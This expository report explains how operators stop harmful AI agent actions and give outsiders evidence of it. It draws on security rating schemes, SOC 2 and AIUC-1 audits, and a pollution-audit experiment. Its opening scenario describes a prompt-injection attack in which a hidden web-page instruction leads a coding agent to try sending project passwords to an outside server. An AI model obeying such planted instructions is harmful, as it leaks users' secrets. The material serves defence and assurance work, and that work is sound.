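# Preventing harmful AI agent actions and proving it to outsiders

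## Stopping a harmful action and proving to outsiders that it was stopped

Organisations that run AI agents need to stop the agents from taking harmful actions, and to give customers, regulators or the public good reason to believe that they did so. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, gives a similar working description: a system that uses outside tools to pursue goals for a user. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs the agent and its controls. Several companies may share that role, since one may train the model, another supply the tools and a third deploy the agent.

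### A blocked request

Suppose a software firm asks a coding agent, which can read and edit files and run commands, to fix a fault in a billing program. While looking for help, the agent opens a web page where someone has hidden an instruction to collect the passwords in the project folder and send them to a certain server. This attack, called prompt injection, works when a system does not clearly separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. The agent writes a command to send the passwords. The firm's network gateway checks every outgoing connection against a list of approved destinations. The server is not on the list, so the gateway blocks the connection and the passwords are not sent.

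The gateway is a preventive control, which means it blocks a harmful action before it takes effect. A detective control identifies a harmful action during or after the event. An example is a program that searches the network records every night for odd traffic and alerts an engineer. With the nightly search alone, the firm would have learned of the theft hours after losing the passwords. The Frontier Model Forum recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning loop for cases like this, because text on a web page cannot change what those limits permit.

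A bank that may give the firm its customer records asks whether the agents could leak them. The firm claims that no agent on its systems can send data to an unapproved server. Evidence is anything that bears on whether this claim is true, such as the gateway's settings, the log entry for the refused connection or the result of a test. The bank is the relying party, the one who acts on the answer. A regulator, an insurer or a member of the public could also be one. If someone independent of the firm examines the evidence and reports on it, the bank has third-party assurance. In the software industry, this is often an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, and SOC 2 is the best-known kind.

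The refused connection is evidence that one route was closed on one afternoon, but the bank wants to know whether every route was closed every day, including days when the log is empty. An empty log is equally consistent with an agent that behaved and a gateway that missed something.

A safety case is one way to close that gap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. For the coding agent, the developer might argue that all outgoing traffic passes through the gateway and that the gateway refuses unlisted servers, so leaks are rare enough for the bank's purposes as long as the firm keeps to this network and this set of tools. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker receives it. The reviewer may be a colleague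 of the developer, and then the document helps the firm to think but gives the bank no third-party assurance.

Both the gateway and the evidence about it need a threat model, a statement of who or what might defeat them, and with what abilities and motives. The gateway's threat model includes the author of the hostile web page and the agent, which might also do something harmful by mistake. The threat model for the evidence must also include the firm, because it wants the bank's business and controls nearly everything the bank would look at.

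### Four combinations

An operator can succeed at stopping a harmful action or at convincing outsiders that it was stopped, and still fail at the other. In the table, "persuasive evidence" means evidence that a sensible outsider would accept, whether or not it is correct.

| | The bank holds persuasive evidence | The bank holds none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm stops the leak | Stopped and shown: an independent tester has tried to send data out from the agent's workspace, found every route closed and told the bank. | Stopped but not shown: the gateway works just as well, but the bank has only the firm's word for it. |
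| The firm does not stop the leak | Shown but not stopped: the bank has a clean report on the gateway, while the agent sends the passwords through a software-download service that bypasses it. | Neither: the agent runs on a developer's laptop with open internet access, the passwords leave, and nobody had examined anything. |

Computer security experts have long known that a product can have protection without proof, or proof without protection. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) gives an example of the first. A vendor that builds a product in a guarded facility, with security-cleared staff and extensive documentation, earns a high assurance rating. An identical product from uncleared developers, without the paperwork, would probably get a much lower rating, although it is not necessarily less secure. Theaker of a sound but undocumented product therefore loses sales.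 Everyone else is worse off too, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains for AI companies: when buyers cannot observe quality, careful developers pay for safety while careless ones make similar claims and spend less.

As an example of proof without protection, the National Research Council describes early systems that attached passwords to files instead of to people. This looked like access control but didn't provide adequate accountability, because the system couldn't distinguish between people who knew the same file's password. The committee also found that none of the computers then holding a US government security rating had network software in the version the government examined, even though many of them were going to be connected to networks. Adding the software formally voided the rating and introduced critical code that no evaluator had seen. Such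 failures can happen without anyone lying. Proof without protection is probably the more dangerous of the two mixed cases, because a bank with a misleading report hands over records that it might have kept if it had no report.

### The operator's own log

The gateway's log is close to ideal evidence for the firm's engineers. They know which program wrote each line, they can compare the log with the agent's own record of its commands, and they want to know if it is wrong. The Frontier Model Forum lists audit logs among the ordinary tools that companies deploying agents use to help investigate incidents.

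The bank receives the log as a text file, and someone at the firm could have edited it, removed unfavorable entries, or chosen a week with few problems. Even an honest and complete gateway log omits traffic that bypassed the gateway. The firm may also be unable to share the whole log, since it is likely to contain other customers' business and details useful to an attacker. A log that records the firm's own failure is fairly credible, because the firm had no motive to invent it. Cryptographic signatures can make later edits detectable, but a favorable log is still weak evidence to an outsider when the firm wrote, stored and selected it.

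The National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) set out what an ordinary commercial operating system should do to control access to files. It required the system to record security-relevant actions and present the record to authorised administrators. It also listed the conditions under which the protection holds, including one labelled A.NO_EVIL_ADM, which is that the administrators "are not careless, willfully negligent, or hostile". Engineers who are themselves the administrators can reasonably assume this, but the bank can't, because much of what it wants to find out is whether the people in charge of the system are careful and honest.

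Brundage and colleagues find the same split in AI generally. A company's statements about its own systems may draw on deep inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may have no conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. They argue that experience in other industries justifies scepticism towards companies "checking their own homework". They propose outside audits with secure access to non-public information. The strictest of these would let the auditor rule out serious deception by the company as well as honest error, but in January 2026 they judged such audits not yet feasible.

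### Design, owner and threat model

How much stopping a harmful action differs from proving that it was stopped depends on three questions. The first, about design, is whether one mechanism can do both or the firm needs a separate set of records and tests. A gateway built only to stop actions can change hourly, and its engineers have reason to keep its rules secret from attackers. But an assessor needs settings that stay fixed long enough to examine, and findings that she can share with the bank.

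The engineers who run the gateway understand it best and can fix it fastest, but a bad finding would also embarrass them most. Someone has to decide who collects the evidence, who judges it, and who the judge reports to.

The threat model may be the most important difference between stopping a harmful action and proving that it was stopped. If the gateway only has to withstand hostile web pages and a misbehaving agent, but the evidence also has to withstand a dishonest operator, then a design that is fully adequate for prevention can still provide very little proof.

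An older view, by contrast, is that good evidence comes from building prevention so that someone can check it. The US Department of Defense (1985) adopted this view in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book. The book centres on the reference monitor, an idea from a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. It has to meet three requirements: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The first two requirements serve prevention. Being small doesn't prevent anything by itself, and the stated purpose of that requirement is to let people establish that the mechanism works.

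The Department of Defense limited systems whose makers had added protection after building them to its lower ratings. In such a system, nearly the whole machine has to be trusted, which makes the trusted part too complex to analyse. Evaluators can only test it, and because no test of something so complex is exhaustive, a later attack may still succeed. The same reasoning applies to the coding agent. If all its traffic passes through one short program, engineers can enforce the rules there and an assessor has one thing to read. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. Because the agent's actions pass through the harness, it is a natural place for enforcement, monitoring, verification and logging.

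This argument is strong on design but weaker on the threat model. A gateway that is simple enough to read helps only people whom the operator allows to read it and who can confirm that the machine is running the same program. For systems in its top class, the Department of Defense did require procedures to ensure that customers received exactly the software in the master copy. But those customers ran the systems on their own premises, whereas a bank that relies on somebody else's agent never has possession of the machine.

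### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Government schemes for rating computer security have tried both arrangements, first grading protection and evidence together and later separating them.

The Orange Book gives each system a single rating that covers both its security features and the evidence that they work. Of its six fundamental requirements, four concern controls on access to information and two concern how anyone can obtain credible assurance that those controls work. The seven classes, from lowest to highest, are D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. CESG, then the British government's technical authority on information security, wrote in *Common Criteria Certification* that the American scheme treated features and evidence as "indivisible". However, A1 has the same functions as B3 and differs only in requiring more rigorous proof, including a formal specification of the design.

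The National Research Council called this arrangement "bundled" and saw merits in it. Evaluators kept seeing the same few combinations and became quicker at judging them. Vendors could aim at a small number of targets and spread the cost over many buyers. Inexpert customers were less likely to order something foolish, such as elaborate access controls with no audit records. But vendors got no credit for building useful protections that were not on the list, and the committee thought that naive users believed they could solve a complex problem by buying a product with the right rating. It recommended somewhat less bundling, with guidelines to help people avoid bad combinations.

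France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had meanwhile agreed on a scheme that separated the two. Under the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC, the sponsor who requests an evaluation writes a "security target" listing the protective functions and the threats they should meet. The sponsor also names a level of confidence from E1 to E6, with E0 for products that fail. The old American classes become pairs of coordinates on the new scale:

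| Orange Book class | ITSEC functions | ITSEC confidence level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C2 | F-C2 | E2 |
| B1 | F-B1 | E3 |
| B3 | F-B3 | E5 |
| A1 | F-B3 | E6 |

ITSEC also separates building a product from evaluating it, though the evidence still comes largely from the developer's own work. The sponsor is responsible for testing, and at every level above E1 the evaluator mainly checks the sponsor's results, adding tests to audit them or to look for weaknesses. The evaluator should work closely with the developer, ideally from the start of the project, but "must not suggest how to design or implement" the product. The drafters compared the evaluator to an external financial auditor, who uses a company's internal records but has to remain independent and questioning.

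The Common Criteria, the international standard that followed, kept the separation. In the current editions, one volume catalogues the protective functions (ISO, 2026) and another sets out the assurance requirements (ISO, 2026). The standard's seven evaluation assurance levels concern only assurance (Common Criteria, 2022). They run from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, for which the developer formally verifies the design. A higher level requires more rigorous examination, but no level sets how much protection the product must offer.

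Windows 2000 is the standard example. Microsoft (2002) announced that the operating system had earned EAL4 after a multiyear, multimillion-dollar effort, and quoted a White House adviser on the "higher level of assurance" this gave customers. Microsoft Press' *Microsoft Windows Security* records that the certification was under the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes well-behaved administrators. The National Security Agency wrote that profile for a non-hostile and well-managed community of users, to guard against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security", and stated that it was not meant for determined, well-funded attackers. The profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft supplied more evidence than it had to, but the extra evidence did not extend the profile to serious threats. The TaoSecurity blog post *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News*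 (2005) quotes a rule that buyers tended to miss, which is that one can be more confident that an EAL4 product performs as advertised than an EAL2 product, but it "will not necessarily provide more security".

### Guards and inspectors

In the schemes above, the evaluator mostly looks for a vendor's mistakes and exaggerations. In nuclear security, the outsider must also consider that the operator may be the adversary.

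A state that holds plutonium or highly enriched uranium is responsible for protecting it from thieves and saboteurs, who may have help from an employee. It does this with guards, vaults, fences and alarms. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body in the United Nations system, check under safeguards agreements that the state itself has not diverted material from civilian use to weapons. Even excellent guards cannot provide that assurance, because they work for the state and might well help with a diversion if the government ordered one.

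Inspectors compare the state's accounts with their own measurements, and they install seals and cameras that the state should not be able to defeat unnoticed. They cannot physically stop the state from removing material. Instead, they aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity, which for plutonium is eight kilograms, early enough for other governments to respond, and to deter diversion through the risk of discovery. Inspection is therefore a detective control against the state, while the guards remain a preventive control against everyone else.

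The owners and threat models are separate, but the designs overlap. A state needs accurate accounts of its nuclear material to notice when an employee is stealing it. Inspectors start from the same accounts, but trust them only as far as they can check them by counting, weighing and sampling the material. The bank would have a harder time doing the same with the coding agent, because copying a password leaves the original in place and creates no shortfall to measure.

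## SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents

If the bank asks the software firm for evidence about its agents, the firm will probably send a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed for companies that run services or hold data for others. A SOC 2 report is an attestation report, in which an accountant gives a formal opinion on an organisation's description of its controls. Buyers may also see a newer certificate, AIUC-1, which covers individual AI agents and comes from an insurance company.

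### From management's description to the auditor's opinion

The firm's managers first decide which system the report will cover and which of five categories to include. The security consultancy Tevora lists these as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every examination includes security, and the firm adds others based on its services and what it has promised customers.

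The managers then write a description of the system's software, staff, procedures and data, the firm's main promises to customers, and the controls meant to keep those promises. They also sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate. Auditors call this kind of work an "assertion-based examination", a term that appears in CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*. The auditor gives an opinion on the managers' claim and does not try to find everything that might be wrong with the firm.

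The auditor measures the firm's claim against the Trust Services Criteria, a list of things that controls should achieve. One criterion, for example, is that the organisation authorises, tests and approves changes to its software. The firm chooses its own controls to meet the criteria. Each criterion has "points of focus", which are matters that a good control might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a firm's controls need not address every point, because the firm and the auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria*, managers use the criteria to prepare the report, and both managers and auditors use them to evaluate the controls.

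Suppose the firm lists a control requiring a second engineer to approve every change to its network gateway's list of allowed destinations. The auditor can ask the engineers how they do this, watch one of them make a change, inspect the records of past changes and repeat a step herself. Asking is the weakest method, and she should not rely on it alone.

If she looks at 25 changes and two of them have no second approval, she records two exceptions. She then has to judge how much they matter. If the firm also compares the live list with the approved list every night, and this caught both changes within hours, she may decide that the controls still meet the criterion and give an unqualified (clean) opinion. If the problem is serious, she can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one, or decline to give any because she could not get enough evidence. A clean opinion can therefore come with several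 exceptions further back in the report, and a bank that reads only the opinion will miss them.

The firm normally gives the full report only to customers and others who know enough to interpret it, often under a confidentiality agreement, so the auditor can describe the gateway in more detail than the firm would want an attacker to read. The public gets at most a SOC 3 report, a shorter version without the test results.

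### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. The auditor confirms that the approval step exists and judges whether it would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether people did follow it over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Since the bank is asking about every day, a Type 1 report would help it little. A Type 2 report is much better, although the auditor only examines some of the days.

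Both kinds describe the past. A report on the year to the end of June may reach the bank in September, and the bank may still be relying on it the following spring. Firms often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed. No auditor examines the letter, so for those months the bank again has only the firm's word. This is a bigger problem for agents than for most of what accountants examine, because a firm can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon.

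### Suppliers and customers

Few firms run everything themselves. The coding agent may depend on one company for its servers, another for its model and several more for its tools. The firm can include a supplier's controls in its own report if the supplier cooperates. More often it uses the carve-out method. The firm's description of its system then names the supplier's service and the controls the firm expects the supplier to have, but the auditor does not test those controls. She tests only the firm's monitoring of the supplier, which might include reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report each year.

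If the firm carves out the model developer, the auditor does not test who can alter the model or how the developer checks a new version. The bank can ask for the developer's report, but that report may carve out the developer's cloud provider.

The report also lists controls that the firm leaves to its customers. The bank may have to close the accounts of staff who leave, restrict which folders the agent can open, and review the actions it flags. The auditor's opinion assumes that customers do these things. If the bank does not, the agent could leak records even though every report in the chain is clean and correct about what it covers.

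### The arithmetic of a clean sample

The gateway's list may change 400 times in a year, and the auditor will probably not check every change. If she checks 25 and finds no exceptions, how much can she conclude about all 400?

Let p be the true share of changes without a second approval. The chance that one randomly chosen change is in order is 1 − p, and the chance that all n chosen changes are in order is (1 − p)^n. She looks for the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean sample, and by convention she sets "plausibly" at a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound of

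p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Randomly chosen items, no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of items gives nearly the same answers. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 11.3%, fewer than one in twenty random samples of 25 would come back clean. For the gateway, 25 clean items are compatible with forty-odd unapproved changes among the 400. There may well be none, but the sample alone can't establish that.

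The formula also requires the auditor to choose items at random from a complete list. Auditors sometimes pick items by judgement, in which case the bound does not apply. The firm usually supplies the list. A careful auditor checks it against another source, such as the gateway's own count of changes, but if an engineer altered the gateway and erased the traces, the change would appear in neither.

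For an automated control, auditors often test one case of each kind instead of drawing a sample, because they expect unchanged software to treat the next case the same way. This is reasonable for a gateway that compares an address with a list, but not for the agent, which may respond differently when it sees the same web page twice.

### Careless staff and attackers

Random sampling works well for measuring careless mistakes because they do not depend on what the auditor will look at. An engineer who sometimes forgets the approval step does so at a fairly steady rate, so the rate in the sample is a good guide to the rate in the rest. Halving the number of forgotten approvals also roughly halves the risk from them.

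An attacker can search for inputs that make an agent fail. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent misbehave in only one of every 10,000 wordings. A tester who tries 60 wordings at random has a 99.4% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker whose program tries 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. The agent's failure rate against that attacker is then close to 100%, although the rate across all wordings is still one in 10,000.

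Testing against attackers therefore has to involve people or programs that search for ways to break the agent and refine the attacks that almost work. But a search that finds nothing does not give a clear upper bound on the failure rate. Its value depends on how skilled the searchers were, how long they looked and whether real attackers know something they didn't. This is another reason to put the important limits in the gateway, whose fixed rules an auditor can check.

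### Heartland's clean assessments

Heartland Payment Systems, an American card payment processor, had a serious security flaw even though it passed its compliance assessments year after year. The assessments were done under the card industry's own security standard rather than SOC 2, but they worked similarly, with an outside assessor examining the company's controls and reporting that they met a list of requirements.

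In late 2007 intruders got into Heartland's systems through a web page that passed visitors' text to a database without checking it properly, a weakness called SQL injection. Over the following months they reached the payment network and collected card numbers there. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009. In March, Visa took the company off its list of compliant processors, and Visa's head of risk, Ellen Richey, said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach.

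Replying in an interview with *CSO* magazine that August, Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said that the assessors' audits had been "of no value whatsoever" and that the assessors had been telling the company it was secure. By his account, the reports were wrong when the assessors wrote them. Visa held that the company was out of compliance when the thieves got in, whatever an earlier assessment had found. That claim is hard to test, because investigators who search a company after a breach can nearly always find some requirement it failed to meet. Either way, the reports would have misled a bank that relied on them. Sampling also misses this kind of weakness, since the intruders needed only one faulty page.

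### AI in the SOC 2 criteria

Auditors in December 2026 still use criteria that the AICPA published in 2017, with points of focus revised in 2022. The criteria predate AI agents but cover some of the systems and procedures around them. An auditor can test a firm's gateway, password store and procedure for software changes if the firm lists them. A firm's use of AI can also affect an examination less directly. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a training session for companies, includes the system description, the risk assessment, model reliability and whether the audit team has the right skills among the topics to consider.

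No SOC 2 criterion requires anyone to test the agent by attacking it. Tevora's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out that a clean SOC 2 report doesn't show whether a vendor's agent resists prompt injection, leaks one customer's data to another or "invents a refund policy under pressure". Tevora sells help with these certifications, but its point follows from the criteria.

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA's October 2026 draft reorganises the SOC 2 criteria and adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms may adopt them early. *AICPA Seeks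 Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that in November the AICPA also proposed an update to the separate criteria for the description that managers write.

The AI material Umesh lists is made up of points of focus, and current guidance does not require a firm to address every one. Unless the AICPA changes that rule too, a firm could receive a clean report in 2028 without anyone having tested its agent against prompt injection, if its auditor thought other controls were enough. The new points will still give auditors a reason to ask about prompt injection, and customers a reason to wonder about a report that leaves it out.

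### How an agent earns an AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to fill this gap. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society controls concern the use of an agent for cyberattacks or other large-scale harm. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

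An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, whereas a SOC 2 report covers an organisation's controls. To get an AIUC-1 certificate, the vendor needs an audit of its documents and controls and a technical test in which someone tries to make the agent misbehave. The accounting firm Sensiba, which audits under the scheme, says the auditor reviews production code, settings and logs, and the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. Testing with thousands of prompts is much better than testing with 25, but the percentages in the table above would apply only if future attackers drew their prompts from the same pool as the testers.

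AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund to show how a control objective, evidence and testing fit together. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within the limits set for its task. The evidence for this includes the settings that restrict its tools (requirement D003.1), its transaction limits (D003.2) and the records of its tool calls (D003.3). A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data (D004.1). A report records the findings, any repairs and the remaining risk, and the financial institution decides whether it can accept that risk.

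In this example, the same design largely serves both to prevent harmful actions and to prove it to outsiders. The auditor inspects the same transaction limit that blocks the refund, and engineers would want the tool-call records even without an audit. However, human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) is a supplemental control that applies only if the vendor has selected it, so customers should check whether a person approves large refunds.

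AIUC also warned the Board against relying on an agent's written reasoning as a record of what it did, because the reasoning may not reflect the steps the model actually took. It recommends execution records instead, which cover inputs and outputs, tool calls and their results, the permissions used, human approvals and the resulting actions. These are better evidence of the agent's conduct, but they have the same weakness as any log the operator keeps.

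### Retests and scope

The certificate lasts for twelve months and requires a technical retest at least every quarter, much more often than a yearly SOC 2 examination. A vendor that changes its model the day after a test may still run the new one for almost three months before the next test. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that certain changes should also prompt a review of the affected parts of a system, including a new model version, new tools, wider permissions and changes to an agent's memory. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results, since the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit.

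AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so before testing starts, the vendor chooses which of its products to certify and where that product ends. According to Tevora, a vendor can exclude a mandatory requirement if it documents a business reason that the auditor accepts, and it can replace a core control with another that achieves the same result. The auditor signs a Statement of Applicability that records what the assessment covered and left out. Tevora concludes that two valid certificates can rest on quite different assessments.

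Some flexibility is sensible, because an internal tool that summarises meetings should not need the same controls as an agent that moves money. The certificate and audit report also show these choices, so a careful buyer can find them, but many buyers will see only a badge. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association that contributed to AIUC-1, now lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 "trustmark" in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. Buyers misread Common Criteria ratings in much the same way.

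The AICPA and AIUC have since paired the SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). On 19 October, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the partnership, which the partners describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Avani Desai runs Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, so she has a commercial interest in the scheme. She calls the offering promising but adds that better methods cannot make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence, neither of which the White House's September accord with AI companies defined.

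The pairing makes sense for the bank because the SOC 2 half can cover who may change the gateway and whether they followed the rules all year, while the AIUC-1 half can cover what the agent does when someone attacks it. The bank still has to check that both halves concern the same system. The finance software company BlackLine earned its AIUC-1 certificate in November, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) relays its statement that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to do so. A customer would need the Statement of Applicability to learn which of the platform's agents the assessors tested, and with which tools.

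### AIUC's several roles

In AIUC-1 certification, AIUC tests the agent and a separate organisation audits it. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes four steps, which take most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff carry out the first three. They look for gaps between the vendor's practice and the standard, then help the vendor fix those gaps, including by updating policies and working on the technical implementation. Next, they run the adversarial tests. An auditor such as Schellman then examines the evidence and determines whether the agent conforms to the standard.

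Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and does no consulting for these clients. But AIUC helps repair the product it then tests, which the ITSEC rules did not allow evaluators to do. Helping with repairs makes agents safer sooner, so the arrangement may well be good for prevention. The test results are weaker evidence, though, because a tester who recommended a filter may be slow to look for ways around it.

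AIUC also accredits the auditors. For SOC 2, the AICPA sets the professional standards, and separate accreditation bodies oversee the bodies that certify companies to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. AIUC-1 has no such outside authority. Accreditation does involve some checking. Sensiba held provisional status while it completed a "witness audit", a real audit done under observation, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind also belong to the scheme. These are established firms with reputations to protect, but AIUC decides which of them may take part, and the vendor picks one from the list. The next section describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, on what happens when the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor.

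Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most important question about the certificate. The company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites the security writer Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them an incentive to certify carefully, because they pay for the damage if they certify and insure a bad agent.

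This is a better answer than a rating agency could have given, but how good it is depends on the insurance. It applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and only up to the limits of each policy. It is weaker if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers, or if the fees arrive years before the claims. The policy also may not cover the losses the bank cares about. If the coding agent leaks the bank's records and the policy covers only the firm's legal costs, AIUC has good reason to estimate those costs carefully, but less reason to estimate the harm to the bank's customers.

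## Gujarat's pollution audits and the question of who pays the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, as under SOC 2, the auditor may lose work by reporting bad news. Learning how often this distorts the findings requires comparing them with the truth, which is rarely possible. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made that comparison for industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they changed the audit terms for about half of the plants, chosen at random, and hired engineers to measure the pollution again.

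### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and boiler chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

The court anticipated conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, much as AIUC's auditors need accreditation from AIUC. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

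Judging by the price of audits, these safeguards seem to have done little. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. The industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

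### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 plants came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised. The fee covered the cost of the measurements and a small profit.

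The third change was the "backcheck", in which staff from independent engineering colleges visited plants without notice and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, for the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit. The auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which plants would get one.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

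(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings,

where the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. They averaged the results for water and for air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the backchecks scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

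### False reports of compliance

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. The results were most striking for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The repeat readings had no such cluster, which they would have had if the plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required.

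| Final audit season of 2010 | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

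The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The gap of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre for biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, which is twice the legal limit of 30.

In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. This helped them check whether the new rules looked more effective than they were because the higher pay attracted better auditors. Across the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The comparison with backchecks points in the same direction when limited to the same auditors, but it is less certain because it rests on far fewer readings. The old rules evidently led firms that could do honest work to file false reports, so a bank that checks only an auditor's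 qualifications and reputation may overlook the effect of the rules the auditor works under.

### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the overall difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

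The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The change was small because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones, and many of them still exceeded the limit afterwards. This pattern probably reflects how the regulator penalized violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over.

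More honest evidence therefore improved prevention in Gujarat, which counts against treating evidence and prevention as entirely separate jobs. But this happened where the relying party, the regulator, was likely to act on bad news. If the bank would sign the contract whatever the auditor wrote, an honest report would give the software firm little reason to fix its gateway.

### One package

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Their sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change separately and get useful estimates.

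They do argue that the changes depended on one another. Auditors who get higher fees without backchecks can take the money and keep inventing readings. Backchecks alone do little while plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

There is weaker evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This comparison over time was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same moment. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they thought a backcheck could happen there too.

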